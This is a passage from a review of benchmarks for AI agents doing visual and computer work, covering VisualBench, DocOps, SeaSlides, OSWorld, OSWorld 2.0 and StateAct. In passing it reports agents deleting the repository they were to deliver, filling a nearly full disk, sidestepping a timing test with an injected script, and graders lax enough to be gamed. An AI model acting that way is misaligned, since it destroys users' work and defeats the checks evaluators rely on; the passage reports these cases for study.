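They first measured how often agents check their work without a reminder. On tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, agents ran a recognizable check after only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns, depending on the model. A check counted only if it came before the next editing turn. An agent that edits in ten turns and then tests all the edits together would score 10%, so a low figure doesn't mean that an agent rarely tests its work. The figures also come from coding tasks, so they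 are weak evidence of how often agents view a page or picture.

The VisualBench tasks ask for products such as a brick-breaking game, a 3D lamp that customers can configure, or a page for exploring messy sales data. Zhang and colleagues compared the normal harness with seven modified ones, planning two attempts at each task for each model. The modified harnesses used these methods:

- **Initial instruction.** The system prompt tells the agent to run its work, look at anything visual, try the interactive parts and fix what is wrong.
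- **Reminder.** The agent receives a similar message after it edits a file, up to four times.
- **Recheck.** When the agent tries to finish, or has used 80% of its time, a message asks it to check everything again.
- **Independent review.** A separate model, Qwen3.7-Plus, examines the work and sends its findings to the agent, which can then make repairs.

The reviewer starts with no memory of the agent's conversation. It can open the files and run the product, but is instructed not to change anything. In one version, it receives the task and the agent's changes, and in another, it also receives the agent's trajectory. Each version comes with and without a requirement that it view the product.

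Members of a company's data team then compared pairs of products, one from the normal harness and one from a modified harness. The rating page hid which harness had produced each product and put the two on random sides. Raters read the task and followed a list of things to try. In the brick-breaking game, for example, they moved the paddle, broke some bricks and let the ball drop to see whether they lost a life. They could prefer either product, call a tie, or say both had failed.

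The table gives the net preference, the percentage of comparisons the modified harness won minus the percentage it lost. The last column averages the six models other than Qwen3.8-Max.

| Change to the harness | All seven models | Without Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | −3.2 | −3.5 |
| Reminder after edits | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Recheck before finishing | +2.7 | +2.2 |
| Reviewer sees changes | +21.2 | +11.0 |
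| Reviewer sees changes and must view the product | +23.8 | +12.7 |
| Reviewer sees trajectory | +13.2 | +3.6 |
| Reviewer sees trajectory and must view the product | +21.6 | +9.8 |

Independent review had a clear benefit on these tasks, but telling agents to check their own work did not. The size of the benefit depends heavily on one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which had net preferences between +71.1 and +92.0 with a reviewer. For the other six models, the average gain was at most 13 points. Output from the normal harness would therefore still have won or tied many of the comparisons.

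Each harness had at most 252 comparisons, so a net preference has a standard error of about 5 points, and probably more because the same 18 tasks recur. The scores for the initial instruction and the reminder are therefore consistent with no effect.

Requiring the reviewer to view the product raised the net preference by 2.6 points when the reviewer saw only the changes and by 8.4 points when it saw the trajectory. Neither increase is large compared with the uncertainty, and for DeepSeek V4-Flash the net preference fell in both cases.

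The reviewer had to take screenshots, try the interactive parts, and look again afterward. For anything that moved, it had to compare views from two separate moments, because a single screenshot can't show whether an animation has frozen. It had to mark any part it hadn't viewed as unverified.

The reviewers without this requirement didn't have the dedicated viewing tool. They could still start the product from the command line and read its output, and they were already instructed to judge visual work by its rendered result. Most of the gain from independent review appeared without the requirement or the tool. The tasks may partly explain this. A game that never takes away a life has a functional fault, and the raters were instructed not to let visual polish outweigh missing functions.

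The experiment doesn't show which feature of the reviewer mattered most. The reviewer was a second model with a fresh start, extra computing time and much longer instructions than the agent received for its own checks. Better image perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because coding models that couldn't process images used a tool in which Qwen3.7-Plus, the same model as the reviewer, described their work to them.

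The coding tests suggest why reminders achieve so little. After a reminder, agents ran a recognizable check within two turns 58% to 72% of the time, but they often checked the wrong thing. In one task, an agent was allowed to edit a document only by replacing words with approved synonyms. It confirmed that the document compiled without warnings but missed that some replacements broke the rule. Checking can also spoil correct work, a risk included in the repair formula. While preparing another test of a working website, one agent deleted the repository it was supposed to deliver and couldn't fully restore it.

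A reviewer was more likely to try a case that the agent hadn't considered. For example, MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a search pattern to find dates in lines that also contained an internet address, but all its examples put the address first. The reviewer tried a line with the date first, the pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed the problem. Across the four review designs, average accuracy on Terminal-Bench rose by 5.9 to 9.5 points, at 1.13 to 1.25 times the normal cost.

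### Faults in the file and faults on the page

A picture of a document leaves out much of what makes the document work. Suppose the café owner wants the average price at the bottom of the menu spreadsheet. If the agent types in the number instead of a formula, the sheet looks correct, but the average won't change when the prices do. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to catch this kind of mistake. It has 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files, and its graders use ordinary code to examine the structure of the finished file.

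One Excel grader checks that the agent entered formulas for the totals, then recalculates the totals from the data. A PowerPoint grader looks for a real table, because some agents lay text boxes over a slide to imitate one. The graders also check that the agent did not change certain parts of the document, such as hidden worksheets or existing styles.

The best setup, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding harness Codex with written guides for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. The most common failure was producing a plausible file without checking requirements such as formulas or heading levels. A screenshot would not have exposed many of these mistakes.

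Checks of the file can also be wrong. A doctoral student reviewed 128 of the graders' decisions and agreed with 122. In one of the three cases that the grader wrongly passed, the agent had put the slides in the right order but changed their dimensions. The grader didn't check the dimensions, but someone opening the presentation might well have noticed the change. In a case that the grader wrongly failed, the agent had correctly removed a blank page, but the grader's code was written for a particular way of storing page breaks.

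Jiang and colleagues also damaged 36 correct files in five ways, and the graders caught 174 of the 180 faults. This is good evidence that the graders detect the kinds of damage they were built for. It doesn't show that the files looked good, because no grader rendered them.

The table compares what the two kinds of check can find.

| Fault | In the file | On the rendered page |
|---|---|---|
| A typed number where a formula should be | Visible | Looks correct |
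| Text boxes that imitate a table | Visible | Looks correct |
| Missing PDF bookmarks | Visible | Pages look correct |
| The leftover "Welcome Title" on Leo's slide | Visible | Visible |
| Pale text on a pale background | Easy to miss | Visible |
| A price misread from the menu photograph | Looks correct | Looks correct |

A good harness can therefore use both, starting with the one that takes less compute. *SeaSlides* (Fang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a system for making presentations that does this. The model writes the content and chooses components such as timelines, while templates control fonts and positions. The system first checks for errors that stop the slides from building. Scripts then check for blank pages, signs of overflowing text and unmet requirements. The agent inspects the rendered slides only after these checks pass, looking for problems such as poor contrast, a confusing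 visual hierarchy or badly displayed equations.

To see what each stage contributed, Fang and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran the system on 40 tasks. They did this for a version that writes web pages in HTML and for another that uses the typesetting language Typst. GPT-5.5 scored the results from 1 to 5. The published average includes a score for how readable the underlying source is, which the audience never sees. Taking that out leaves these approximate scores for content and style:

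| Stage removed | HTML | Typst |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09 | 4.03 |
| Build errors | 3.62 | 2.47 |
| Scripted checks | 3.98 | 3.64 |
| Visual review | 3.85 | 3.81 |

The build-error stage mattered most, especially in Typst, where only 21 of the 40 presentations were usable without it. Removing the visual review lowered scores by about 0.2 points in both versions, roughly twice the drop in the published average. In HTML, removing the visual review lowered scores more than removing the scripted checks did.

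These figures measure what visual review adds after the other stages have caught many faults. The templates also prevent some layout mistakes, since the model doesn't choose coordinates. An agent that chooses the position of every box itself, as in Leo's slide, would probably gain more from visual review. Each condition ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Whether the model or the harness is at fault

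The model was mainly responsible for the failure to inspect Leo's slide. Its professional rules required it to check the layout, and its general instructions required it to verify the result, not just run tools. It had already viewed three images in the same task, so it was able to inspect them. The benchmark also provides a tool for rendering slides, which was presumably available in this task.

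But the harness let the agent finish anyway. A program can easily check whether an agent has rendered a file since its last edit, and keep the task open until it has. The VisualBench results suggest that changing the process like this can work better than adding another instruction, although they support a separate reviewer more than a second check by the agent itself. The models were the same in every condition, so the improvement came from the harness and the reviewer it added.

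DocOps shows how much a harness can affect scores. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document tools, 52.4% with a simple command-line harness and 64.8% in Codex without the written guides. The differences come partly from the freedom to write code and examine files, and partly from the low step limit that came with the fixed tools. On its own, the low score with the fixed tools would have been weak evidence of what GPT-5.5 could do with documents.

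An agent can still misunderstand what it sees when a harness forces it to look. The agent that wrote the video tutorial opened its screenshots and approved the wrong ones. A second model may make the same mistake, and StateAct's separate checker let most faulty results through. To catch errors like these, an agent needs better perception or a more reliable source to compare with.

*TOBench* used a single harness for all its models, so its scores don't show how many failures a better process would prevent. Running the same tasks with a reviewer that has to view the finished file would give an estimate. Such a reviewer would probably have caught the leftover title on Leo's slide. It might also have noticed the misplaced signatures on the lease, but Qwen3.5-Plus would still have had to put them in the right place, which it failed to do in 35 turns.

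## Computer use: from OSWorld to OSWorld 2.0

A computer-use agent gets a new picture of its work after each step, whereas the agent that made Leo's slide needed a special tool to see it. The best agents' scores on OSWorld rose from 12% in 2024 to 85% in 2026. On OSWorld 2.0, a much longer test released in June 2026, the best agent completed about 20% of the tasks at first.

### How OSWorld works

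*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 369 tasks in ordinary software such as web browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. For each task, a configuration file prepares a virtual computer, for example by opening a presentation. The agent receives an instruction and a screenshot, and controls the mouse and keyboard through short pieces of Python code. Some setups also supply the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and other elements on the screen. When the agent stops, a script written for that task checks whether the relevant files or settings match the required end state.

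Most tasks are short. The median number of actions is six, and the median time people needed was about two minutes. The research group Epoch AI, which reviewed all the tasks, gives the example of filling the background layer of an image with green, which takes six actions. One of the longest tasks, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

In 2024, the best agent completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%. Xie and colleagues found that agents mainly struggled to locate the right element on the screen and to understand how the software worked. By July 2025, the best system had reached 60.76%. In June 2026, R&D World listed 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

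These scores exceed the human figure, but the people in the original study were college students, and some were probably still learning the software. They also took the test before its designers repaired many faulty tasks. The scores therefore don't show that agents use a computer better than an experienced office worker does.

### What the end-state checks grade

OSWorld's designers spent more than 400 hours checking its tasks before the first release, but users reported about 300 faults over the next 15 months. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people fixed them. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors. In one task, the setup program could press the arrow keys before the document had loaded, which left the cursor in the wrong place. Some graders accepted only one of several valid results. For example, when a task asked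 for double spacing in the first two paragraphs, an agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone.

The team mostly changed the graders and left the instructions as they were, so part of the rise in scores may come from better grading. Epoch AI later found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks and noted that the designers had changed another 10% of the instructions since the repair.

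Some graders were too strict and others too lax. A rental car task specified only the pickup and return days, but the grader also required the time to be noon. In another task, the user complained that a spreadsheet's cells were too big and wanted to zoom out. The grader checked only that the zoom setting was below the original 260%, so an agent could pass by shrinking the sheet to an impractical 10%, even though the problem would have been obvious on the screen.

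The graders also don't check how the agent completes a task, so a high OSWorld score is weaker evidence of good visual perception than the screenshots might suggest. Epoch AI found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks using only text commands in a terminal. In another 30%, it could replace much of the clicking with commands and Python scripts. One of these tasks is to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The agent needs the screen to find out which spreadsheet is open, but a script can do the rest.

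### Longer workflows in OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces 108 tasks that would take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the original OSWorld tasks. To estimate this, two annotators chose a time range for each task, such as two to five hours, and the researchers combined the midpoints.

The researchers built 31 websites for the benchmark, including imitations of email, banking and team-chat services. This lets them control what the agent finds and read each site's final state. The information for a task is often spread across several sites and files. In some tasks, a new message arrives while the agent is working and changes the requirements. In others, a document is missing or two records conflict, and the agent has to ask a simulated user for help.

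Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which determine both a partial score and strict success. Most of the points depend on code checks, and 11.5% depend on a model judge.

Harmful side effects don't necessarily lower either score. In one audio-mixing task, an agent saw that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of files anyway and filled the disk. The researchers report eight kinds of side effect separately.

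### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, a researcher wants to be reimbursed for the costs of attending the NeurIPS conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The reimbursement policy is already open, and browser tabs show the researcher's email, bank account and expense system. The user tells the agent to follow the policy and take personal details from an earlier claim. An email that arrives during the task can change what the new claim should contain.

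The agent found the account code for each type of expense at step 9, then searched the inbox for receipts. One receipt for a four-night stay lists $1,846.00 for the nights, $260.61 for a service fee and $247.38 for taxes before the total of $2,353.99. The expense system would probably accept any of these amounts, so entering the wrong one could go unnoticed, as with the misread menu price.

At step 139, the agent opened an old claim to find the employee number and cost center, which don't appear anywhere else. At step 249, it filtered the bank transactions to compare the travel charges with the receipts. It later wrote a Python script that put screenshots of the evidence into three Word documents. Finally, it filled in five expense lines, attached the documents and submitted the claim at step 492.

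The run earned a partial score of 0.76 but failed the strict measure. The agent entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lost points to the difficulty of reading precise policy rules and applying them correctly over so many steps. The agent would probably have noticed the missing images if it had opened the finished attachments and compared them with the receipts.

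### Results by length and type of challenge

Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the original OSWorld 2.0 paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. It had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks with a partial score of 49.5%. Their partial scores differed by only about five points, but Opus completed about 1.6 times as many tasks. Opus also cost more, at about $72 per task compared with $26 for GPT-5.5.

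The table shows strict success by the estimated time a person would need. It covers Claude Opus 4.7 instead of 4.8.

| Estimated time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45–90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90–137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137–163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Success falls as the tasks get longer, but both models failed at least three quarters of even the shortest ones, so length beyond 45 minutes can't be the only reason for the low overall scores. The zeros in the last row are imprecise estimates, because failing all 17 tasks is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 18%.

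Some tasks that people find easy were hard for agents. Of the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for the tested agents (average partial score below 30%) and only 11.1% were easy (above 70%). These percentages fit either 9 or 18 tasks, so they are rough. Yuan and colleagues explain that a person can easily close a moving pop-up or look over an edited video, while an agent that receives occasional screenshots can't do either reliably.

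The moving pop-up appears in a hotel-booking task. An agent can find the close button in the screenshot and click exactly where it saw it, but by then the pop-up has moved. Neither a question about a still image nor a text-only tool test would reveal this failure, because it comes from combining perception with action. But only six tasks have a screen that changes in this way, so such failures can explain little of the low overall score. Opus 4.7 also got past the pop-up.

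The researchers labeled each task with the challenges it contains, and many tasks have several labels. The table gives the partial score and then strict success for some of the main groups.

| Challenge | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information the instruction doesn't give | 43 | 47.3% / 14.0% | 50.4% / 18.6% |
| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 50.6% / 14.0% | 52.5% / 11.6% |
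| Resolving conflicting information | 39 | 51.4% / 20.5% | 48.0% / 15.4% |
| Responding to changes during the task | 10 | 46.2% / 30.0% | 45.1% / 30.0% |
| Visual and spatial precision | 45 | 51.2% / 11.1% | 43.9% / 13.3% |
| Editing images, audio, video or 3D models | 30 | 47.0% / 6.7% | 44.0% / 13.3% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that agents are weakest at recovering and keeping track of information that the instruction doesn't provide. The scores don't support their description of the first four challenges in the table as the lowest-scoring. Opus had lower partial scores on the visual and editing tasks than on any of those four, and GPT-5.5 had its lowest strict score on editing.

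The researchers' better evidence comes from reading the agents' runs. For each challenge in a task, they recorded whether the agent handled it, failed because of it, or never faced it. This matters because an agent can fail a visual task for a reason unrelated to vision, or pass without facing the challenge. In a browser game meant to test timing, GPT-5.5 inserted a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. It reached the required score, but the researchers marked the challenge as untested. Their conclusion therefore depends both on the scores and on how accurately they judged the cause of each failure.

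### How the agents fail

The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code. They more often failed because they dropped a constraint, missed a new message, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking the important details.

In a purchase-order task, a manager posts spending rules in a team chat. While the agent is working, new messages add an exception for one item, raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 edited the data inside the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a row it should have left alone. Opus 4.7 relied more on the program's graphical interface and kept the row, but missed a late approval for a purchase. The difficulty was in noticing each change and revising earlier decisions, since any one message was easy to read.

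GPT-5.5 labeled problems in runs by four models, including itself, and people verified the labels. A run could have several problems. The table shows how often five of these problems appeared.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Final result not exactly as required | 85% | 84% |
| Stopped too early | 83% | 80% |
| Lost track of the goal or a constraint | 48% | 54% |
| Misread or could not reliably use the screen | 20% | 46% |
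| Possible fault in the scoring or environment | 43% | 40% |

Opus had trouble with the screen in more than twice as many runs as GPT-5.5, but the two models completed nearly the same share of tasks, 13.9% and 13.0%, when Opus made one tool call per step. GPT-5.5 worked mainly through code and files in 77 of the 108 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus, so it had fewer opportunities to misread the screen. Because the models also differ in other ways, the comparison can't show how much Opus would gain from better vision. The next section covers StateAct and other experiments that give the same model different inputs.

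The last row of the table suggests that some of the low scores may result from faults in the benchmark. In a visa application, Opus 4.7 noticed that a financial certificate showed $12,000 when the program cost $18,000. It asked the user for a corrected certificate, checked it and submitted the form. Opus still lost points, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the way the grader interpreted the answers. The strict scores probably understate how often agents did what the user wanted, although correcting a possible fault would not always turn a failure into a success.

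Recovering from and repairing mistakes took up less than 7% of each model's activity. The researchers counted verification separately, at 9.8% of activity on average. Agents therefore checked their results but rarely went back to fix anything. Since they failed most of their tasks, they must often have missed their errors or left them uncorrected.

Agents also had difficulty with visual checks when they made them. In one task, the agent had to read an engineering drawing and build the part in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. The finished bracket looked plausible but had the wrong geometry, and the run scored 0.35. To catch the error, the agent would have had to compare each dimension with the drawing.

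Most failures had causes other than running out of steps. According to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. With one tool call per step, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of tasks in 150 steps but 13.9% in 500, so the shorter limit would have made it look much weaker than GPT-5.5.

### What the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% shows

Yuan and colleagues argue that high scores on the original OSWorld overstate progress because its tasks are short and rarely involve more than two applications. They are right if people take Opus 4.8's score of 83.5% as the share of ordinary computer work it can do. The results show that success on tasks lasting a few minutes doesn't carry over to work lasting an hour or more.

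But the drop doesn't show that combining perception with tool use lowers an agent's success, because both benchmarks require the agent to read a screen and act on it. The new tasks are longer, use more applications and professional software, and can change while the agent is working. The agent also has to meet about 27 checkpoints to pass, and strict grading can cause a large drop on its own, as explained earlier. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the two scores how much each change contributed.

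The partial score doesn't solve this problem, because Opus 4.8's 54.8% is the average share of checkpoints it passed, while its 83.5% is the share of tasks it completed.

Length could easily have caused a larger drop. If a 1.6-hour task were 48 of the original tasks in a row, and Opus 4.8 had an independent 83.5% chance of completing each one, it would complete about 0.02% of the long tasks. It actually completed 20.6%, the rate expected under the same assumptions for a chain of about nine. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are not chains of old ones, but it fits the earlier finding that agents' success rates on long tasks are often higher than the product of their separate success rates.

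A better way to test the effect of task length would be to divide the OSWorld 2.0 tasks into parts and run each part separately, with the same applications and graders. Wan and colleagues did this for text tasks in APIFlow-Bench. If agents completed most of the parts but few of the full tasks, length would be a major cause of the failures. If they also failed many of the parts, the software or the type of work would be a better explanation.

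### Newer scores

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June 2026, but many are published without the name of the measure used. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the launch page for that family of models, lists an unlabeled 62.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two comparisons show that this is a partial score. The same table lists 54.8% for Opus 4.8, which is that model's partial score in the original paper. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself and got a partial score of 62.7%, with 27.3% strict success.

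The 70.6% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 is a partial score too. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, and Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) both label it that way. Epoch AI uses strict success in its chart instead, so the same model can have very different scores on different sites.

The table shows results for which both measures are available.

| System | Tested by | Strict | Partial |
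|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% |

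Strict success has roughly doubled since the first results, but the best agents still fail more than half of the tasks. The choice of measure can also change the ranking. Sai had a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completed fewer tasks, whichever of the two Muse Spark results we use.

Small differences in the table are unreliable. Steel.dev notes that the June and August releases of the benchmark have different tasks and grading, and that Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 test. Snorkel AI lists two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort without explaining the difference. The higher strict score, 44.33%, matches 43 successes out of 97 tasks but no whole number of successes out of 108. If that run left out 11 tasks that Opus would have failed, its score on the full set would be 39.8%.

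Some scores also cover only the offline subset of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra's partial score of 72.6% is for that subset, so it isn't directly comparable to the others. Claude Fable 5.2's partial score of 89.3%, mentioned in the first section, is for the offline set of the later OSWorld 2.1.

The closest comparison for GPT-6.2 Astra is Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional tasks. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2 on version 1.1. But Yuan and colleagues point out that only 34% of the test's public tasks use graphical software as the main tool. These results therefore depend less on reading and operating a screen.

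## Experiments that give the same information as an image, as text or as program state

OSWorld 2.0 changed the length, software and grading of its tasks together. To isolate the effect of perception, a researcher can keep the task and grading fixed and change only how the model receives the information. If a model does much better with typed text than with a picture of the same text, the picture format is hurting its performance. Most of the experiments below vary only one factor in the two-by-two design described earlier, so they can't isolate a combination effect. One experiment, set in Minecraft, varies both the input and the means of acting.

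### Recognizing text and using it

Shi (2026), in *VLMs Read Aloud*, tested whether models can use the words they recognize in images. Shi took 300 questions about long documents and kept only the passages needed to answer each one, so the models didn't have to search. Each model answered from the original text, from an image of that text, and from its own transcript of the image, with the image removed.

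The transcript separates two kinds of failure. If a model can't make out the letters, its transcript will be wrong too, and answering from it won't help. If the model makes out the letters but fails to use them, it will do better once it has them as text. Shi also asked for a second transcript with a different prompt, and counted a question as recognized if the correct answer appeared there word for word. On those questions, Shi measured what the paper calls the read–use gap:

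gap = accuracy from the model's own transcript − accuracy from the image

When the letters were 15 pixels high, the small open-weight model Qwen3-VL-8B recognized the answer to 84% of the questions. It answered those questions with the following accuracy.

| Input | Accuracy on recognized questions |
|---|---|
| Original text | 70.8% |
| Own transcript | 66.4% |
| Image | 55.7% |

The model scored 15.1 points lower with the image than with the original text, although it had recognized every one of these answers. It regained 10.7 of those points when it worked from its own transcript, but the size of that gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.6 points). The other 4.4 points may come from errors elsewhere in the transcript. Most of the wrong answers were other names from the same passage, and 71% appeared word for word in the transcript.

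Enlarging the letters to 24 pixels cut the gap to 3.8 points, but the image then took 2.6 times as many tokens, the units in which a model processes its input. Larger models recognized more of the text without using it better. As model size increased from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, recognition rose from 62% to 88%, while the gap stayed between about 11 and 14 points.

Models that reason in words before answering had small gaps or none, and usually quoted the passage in their reasoning. When Shi made two of them skip this reasoning, one model's gap rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points and the other's from 6.0 to 13.1. On a subset of 90 questions, the gap was 3.6 points for GPT-6.1 and zero for Gemini 4. The problem may therefore be minor for current agents that reason before each tool call, at least with printed text. When the evidence was entirely in pictures, working from a transcript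 lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 8.3 points.

None of these models had to operate tools, so the experiment can't show whether combining vision and tool use has its own effect. It does show that a transcription score can overstate how well a model will use what it reads. It also makes oracle substitution harder to interpret, because a typed menu could help even an agent that had already recognized every price. Some of the factual errors in MM-ToolSandBox may also involve details the agent could have transcribed correctly.

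### A search agent that sees its history as a picture

Agents accumulate long records of their earlier steps, and some developers turn these records into images to save tokens. In *Reading is not Reasoning*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a search agent that receives its history as text with AgentOCR, which receives it as an image. They gave both agents the same question and history at 10,000 points taken from real searches.

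AgentOCR chose a different type of action from the text agent 29% of the time. Immediately after receiving search results, it stopped and answered 55% of the time, compared with 30% for the text agent. Poor reading explains some of the difference. When asked for facts recorded in the history, such as the latest search query, AgentOCR answered 78% correctly from images and 90% from text. But better reading can't explain its improvement during training, which raised its success on the search questions from 14.0% to 40.1% while its accuracy on the reading test fell from 83% to 78%.

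This experiment comes close to testing whether pictures make tool decisions worse. However, the two agents were trained separately, one with text and the other with images. They would sometimes disagree even if both received identical text, so the 29% probably overstates the effect of the picture. Fan and colleagues also did not include a version of the task without searching, which they would need to isolate a combination effect.

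### Two text versions of one result

The form of the information can matter even when no image is involved. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions and PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Each simulation produces a report, and the agent can also request a second file with the same values to more digits. In one question, the report gave the correct answer, a pH of 2.751, and the second file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only the second file, cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

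The agents always saw the report when the harness pasted it into the conversation. When the harness saved the report and supplied only a table of contents, GPT-5.4 never opened it in 42% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53% and GPT-5.2 in 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in about one run in ten. The longer number was more precise but worse evidence, because the answer options matched the report's precision. In 35 runs, GPT-5.2 saw a number that matched the right option when rounded but a wrong option when truncated. It chose the wrong option in 26 of those runs, while Sonnet did so in 1 of 35.

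PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could rerun every simulation and find where an agent lost the answer. They used a chain of conditional rates like the one described earlier for the menu:

P(computed) × P(seen, given computed) × P(chosen, given seen)

For GPT-5.2 on the questions with numerical answers, the two ways of delivering the report gave:

- **Pasted into the conversation:** 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 ≈ 0.60
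- **Saved to a file:** 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 ≈ 0.47

The agent computed the correct value almost as often in both cases. It lost most of the difference at the last stage, after it had seen the value. (Its overall accuracy was higher than these products because it sometimes reached the right option without seeing the value.)

To remove any difference in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues then stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each of 131 questions and continued the same run with and without saving the report, three times each. Saving the report lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 61.8%. Telling agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them to answer from the report raised the last rate in the chain to about 99%.

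Vision did not cause this loss of 9.4 points. A comparison of a photographed menu with a typed one must therefore keep the number of digits and the first file the agent opens the same in both versions.

### Different files behind the same screen

StateAct, the harness whose separate checker came up earlier, gives an agent direct access to program state: the files, databases and web-page structure behind the screen. Yang and colleagues argue that a screenshot is a poor substitute for this information. If s is the program state and f is the process that draws it, then:

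screen = f(s)

Two program states can produce the same screen, so even an agent with perfect vision can't always recover the state from one screenshot. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays a total of 1,240 may contain a formula or a typed number, a difference that DocOps also tests for. The agent can find out which it is by running a short Python command.

This reasoning holds for a single screenshot, but an agent can also click on the cell and read the formula on the screen. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but note that it takes extra steps. They also argue that small misreadings accumulate over hundreds of steps, so direct access should help most on long tasks. Their results fit this prediction. On the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct completed 78.4% and a screen-controlled agent 77.3%. The table shows the results on OSWorld 2.0, all with Claude Opus 4.8.

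| Setup | Strict success | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Screen control | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Code alone | 15.7% | 45.9% |
| StateAct, code with a screen specialist | 26.9% | 61.6% |
| StateAct, main agent controls the screen itself | 18.5% | 51.3% |

In the full version of StateAct, the main agent works through code and passes visual jobs to a specialist that controls the mouse and keyboard. It called the specialist in 28 of the 108 tasks. These calls made up 1.1% of the main agent's steps, but screen work was about 11% of all model turns when the specialist's turns are included.

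Code alone did worse than screen control, so access to files didn't make the screen unnecessary. The code-only version also lacked StateAct's other specialists and its final check, so the rise from 45.9% to 61.6% can't be attributed to the screen specialist alone.

StateAct's advantage over ordinary screen control also has several possible causes. StateAct adds a browser specialist, a saved plan, a final check and a way of condensing old steps. Its partial score was 57.5% without the final check and 58.7% without the plan and condensing. The score dropped most when the main agent controlled the screen itself, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence for working on program state. But if that agent kept its code tools, the drop is mainly evidence for using a separate screen specialist. The gain in strict success over screen control is only about seven tasks, which could be due to chance.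 The difference in cost is much clearer, at about $8 per task for StateAct and $72 for screen control.

### The finish gate

StateAct has a separate checker, the finish gate, that inspects the saved result when the main agent tries to stop. In one task, the agent had to import 14 calendar events. The downloaded file contained all 14, but the gate checked the calendar's own storage, found only 8 and sent the agent back to work.

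The gate is good at catching missing or misplaced results like these, but it lets most wrong values through. Yang and colleagues judged that a check of the file's structure could have caught only 14 of the 68 imperfect results that the gate passed. The gate did catch some wrong values. In one task, it worked out the status of 40 sales leads from the original sources and found that the agent had taken one from an outdated record. The gate sent back 28 tasks in all, 6 of which ended in full success.

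### Whether reasoning replaces sight as the bottleneck

Yang and colleagues conclude that when an agent has access to program state, its failures on long tasks depend more on its reasoning than on its perception. They assigned one main cause to each of the 79 tasks that StateAct did not complete perfectly.

| Main cause | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, including wrong values and misread instructions | 38 |
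| Faults the finish gate should have caught | 14 |
| Limits with audio, video or real-time interaction, or ambiguous instructions | 22 |
| Not analyzed further | 5 |

Reasoning is the largest category, but it includes wrong values, which an agent can get by misreading a scanned receipt. Yang and colleagues also didn't apply the same labels to the screen-controlled agent, so the table can't show that the bottleneck moved.

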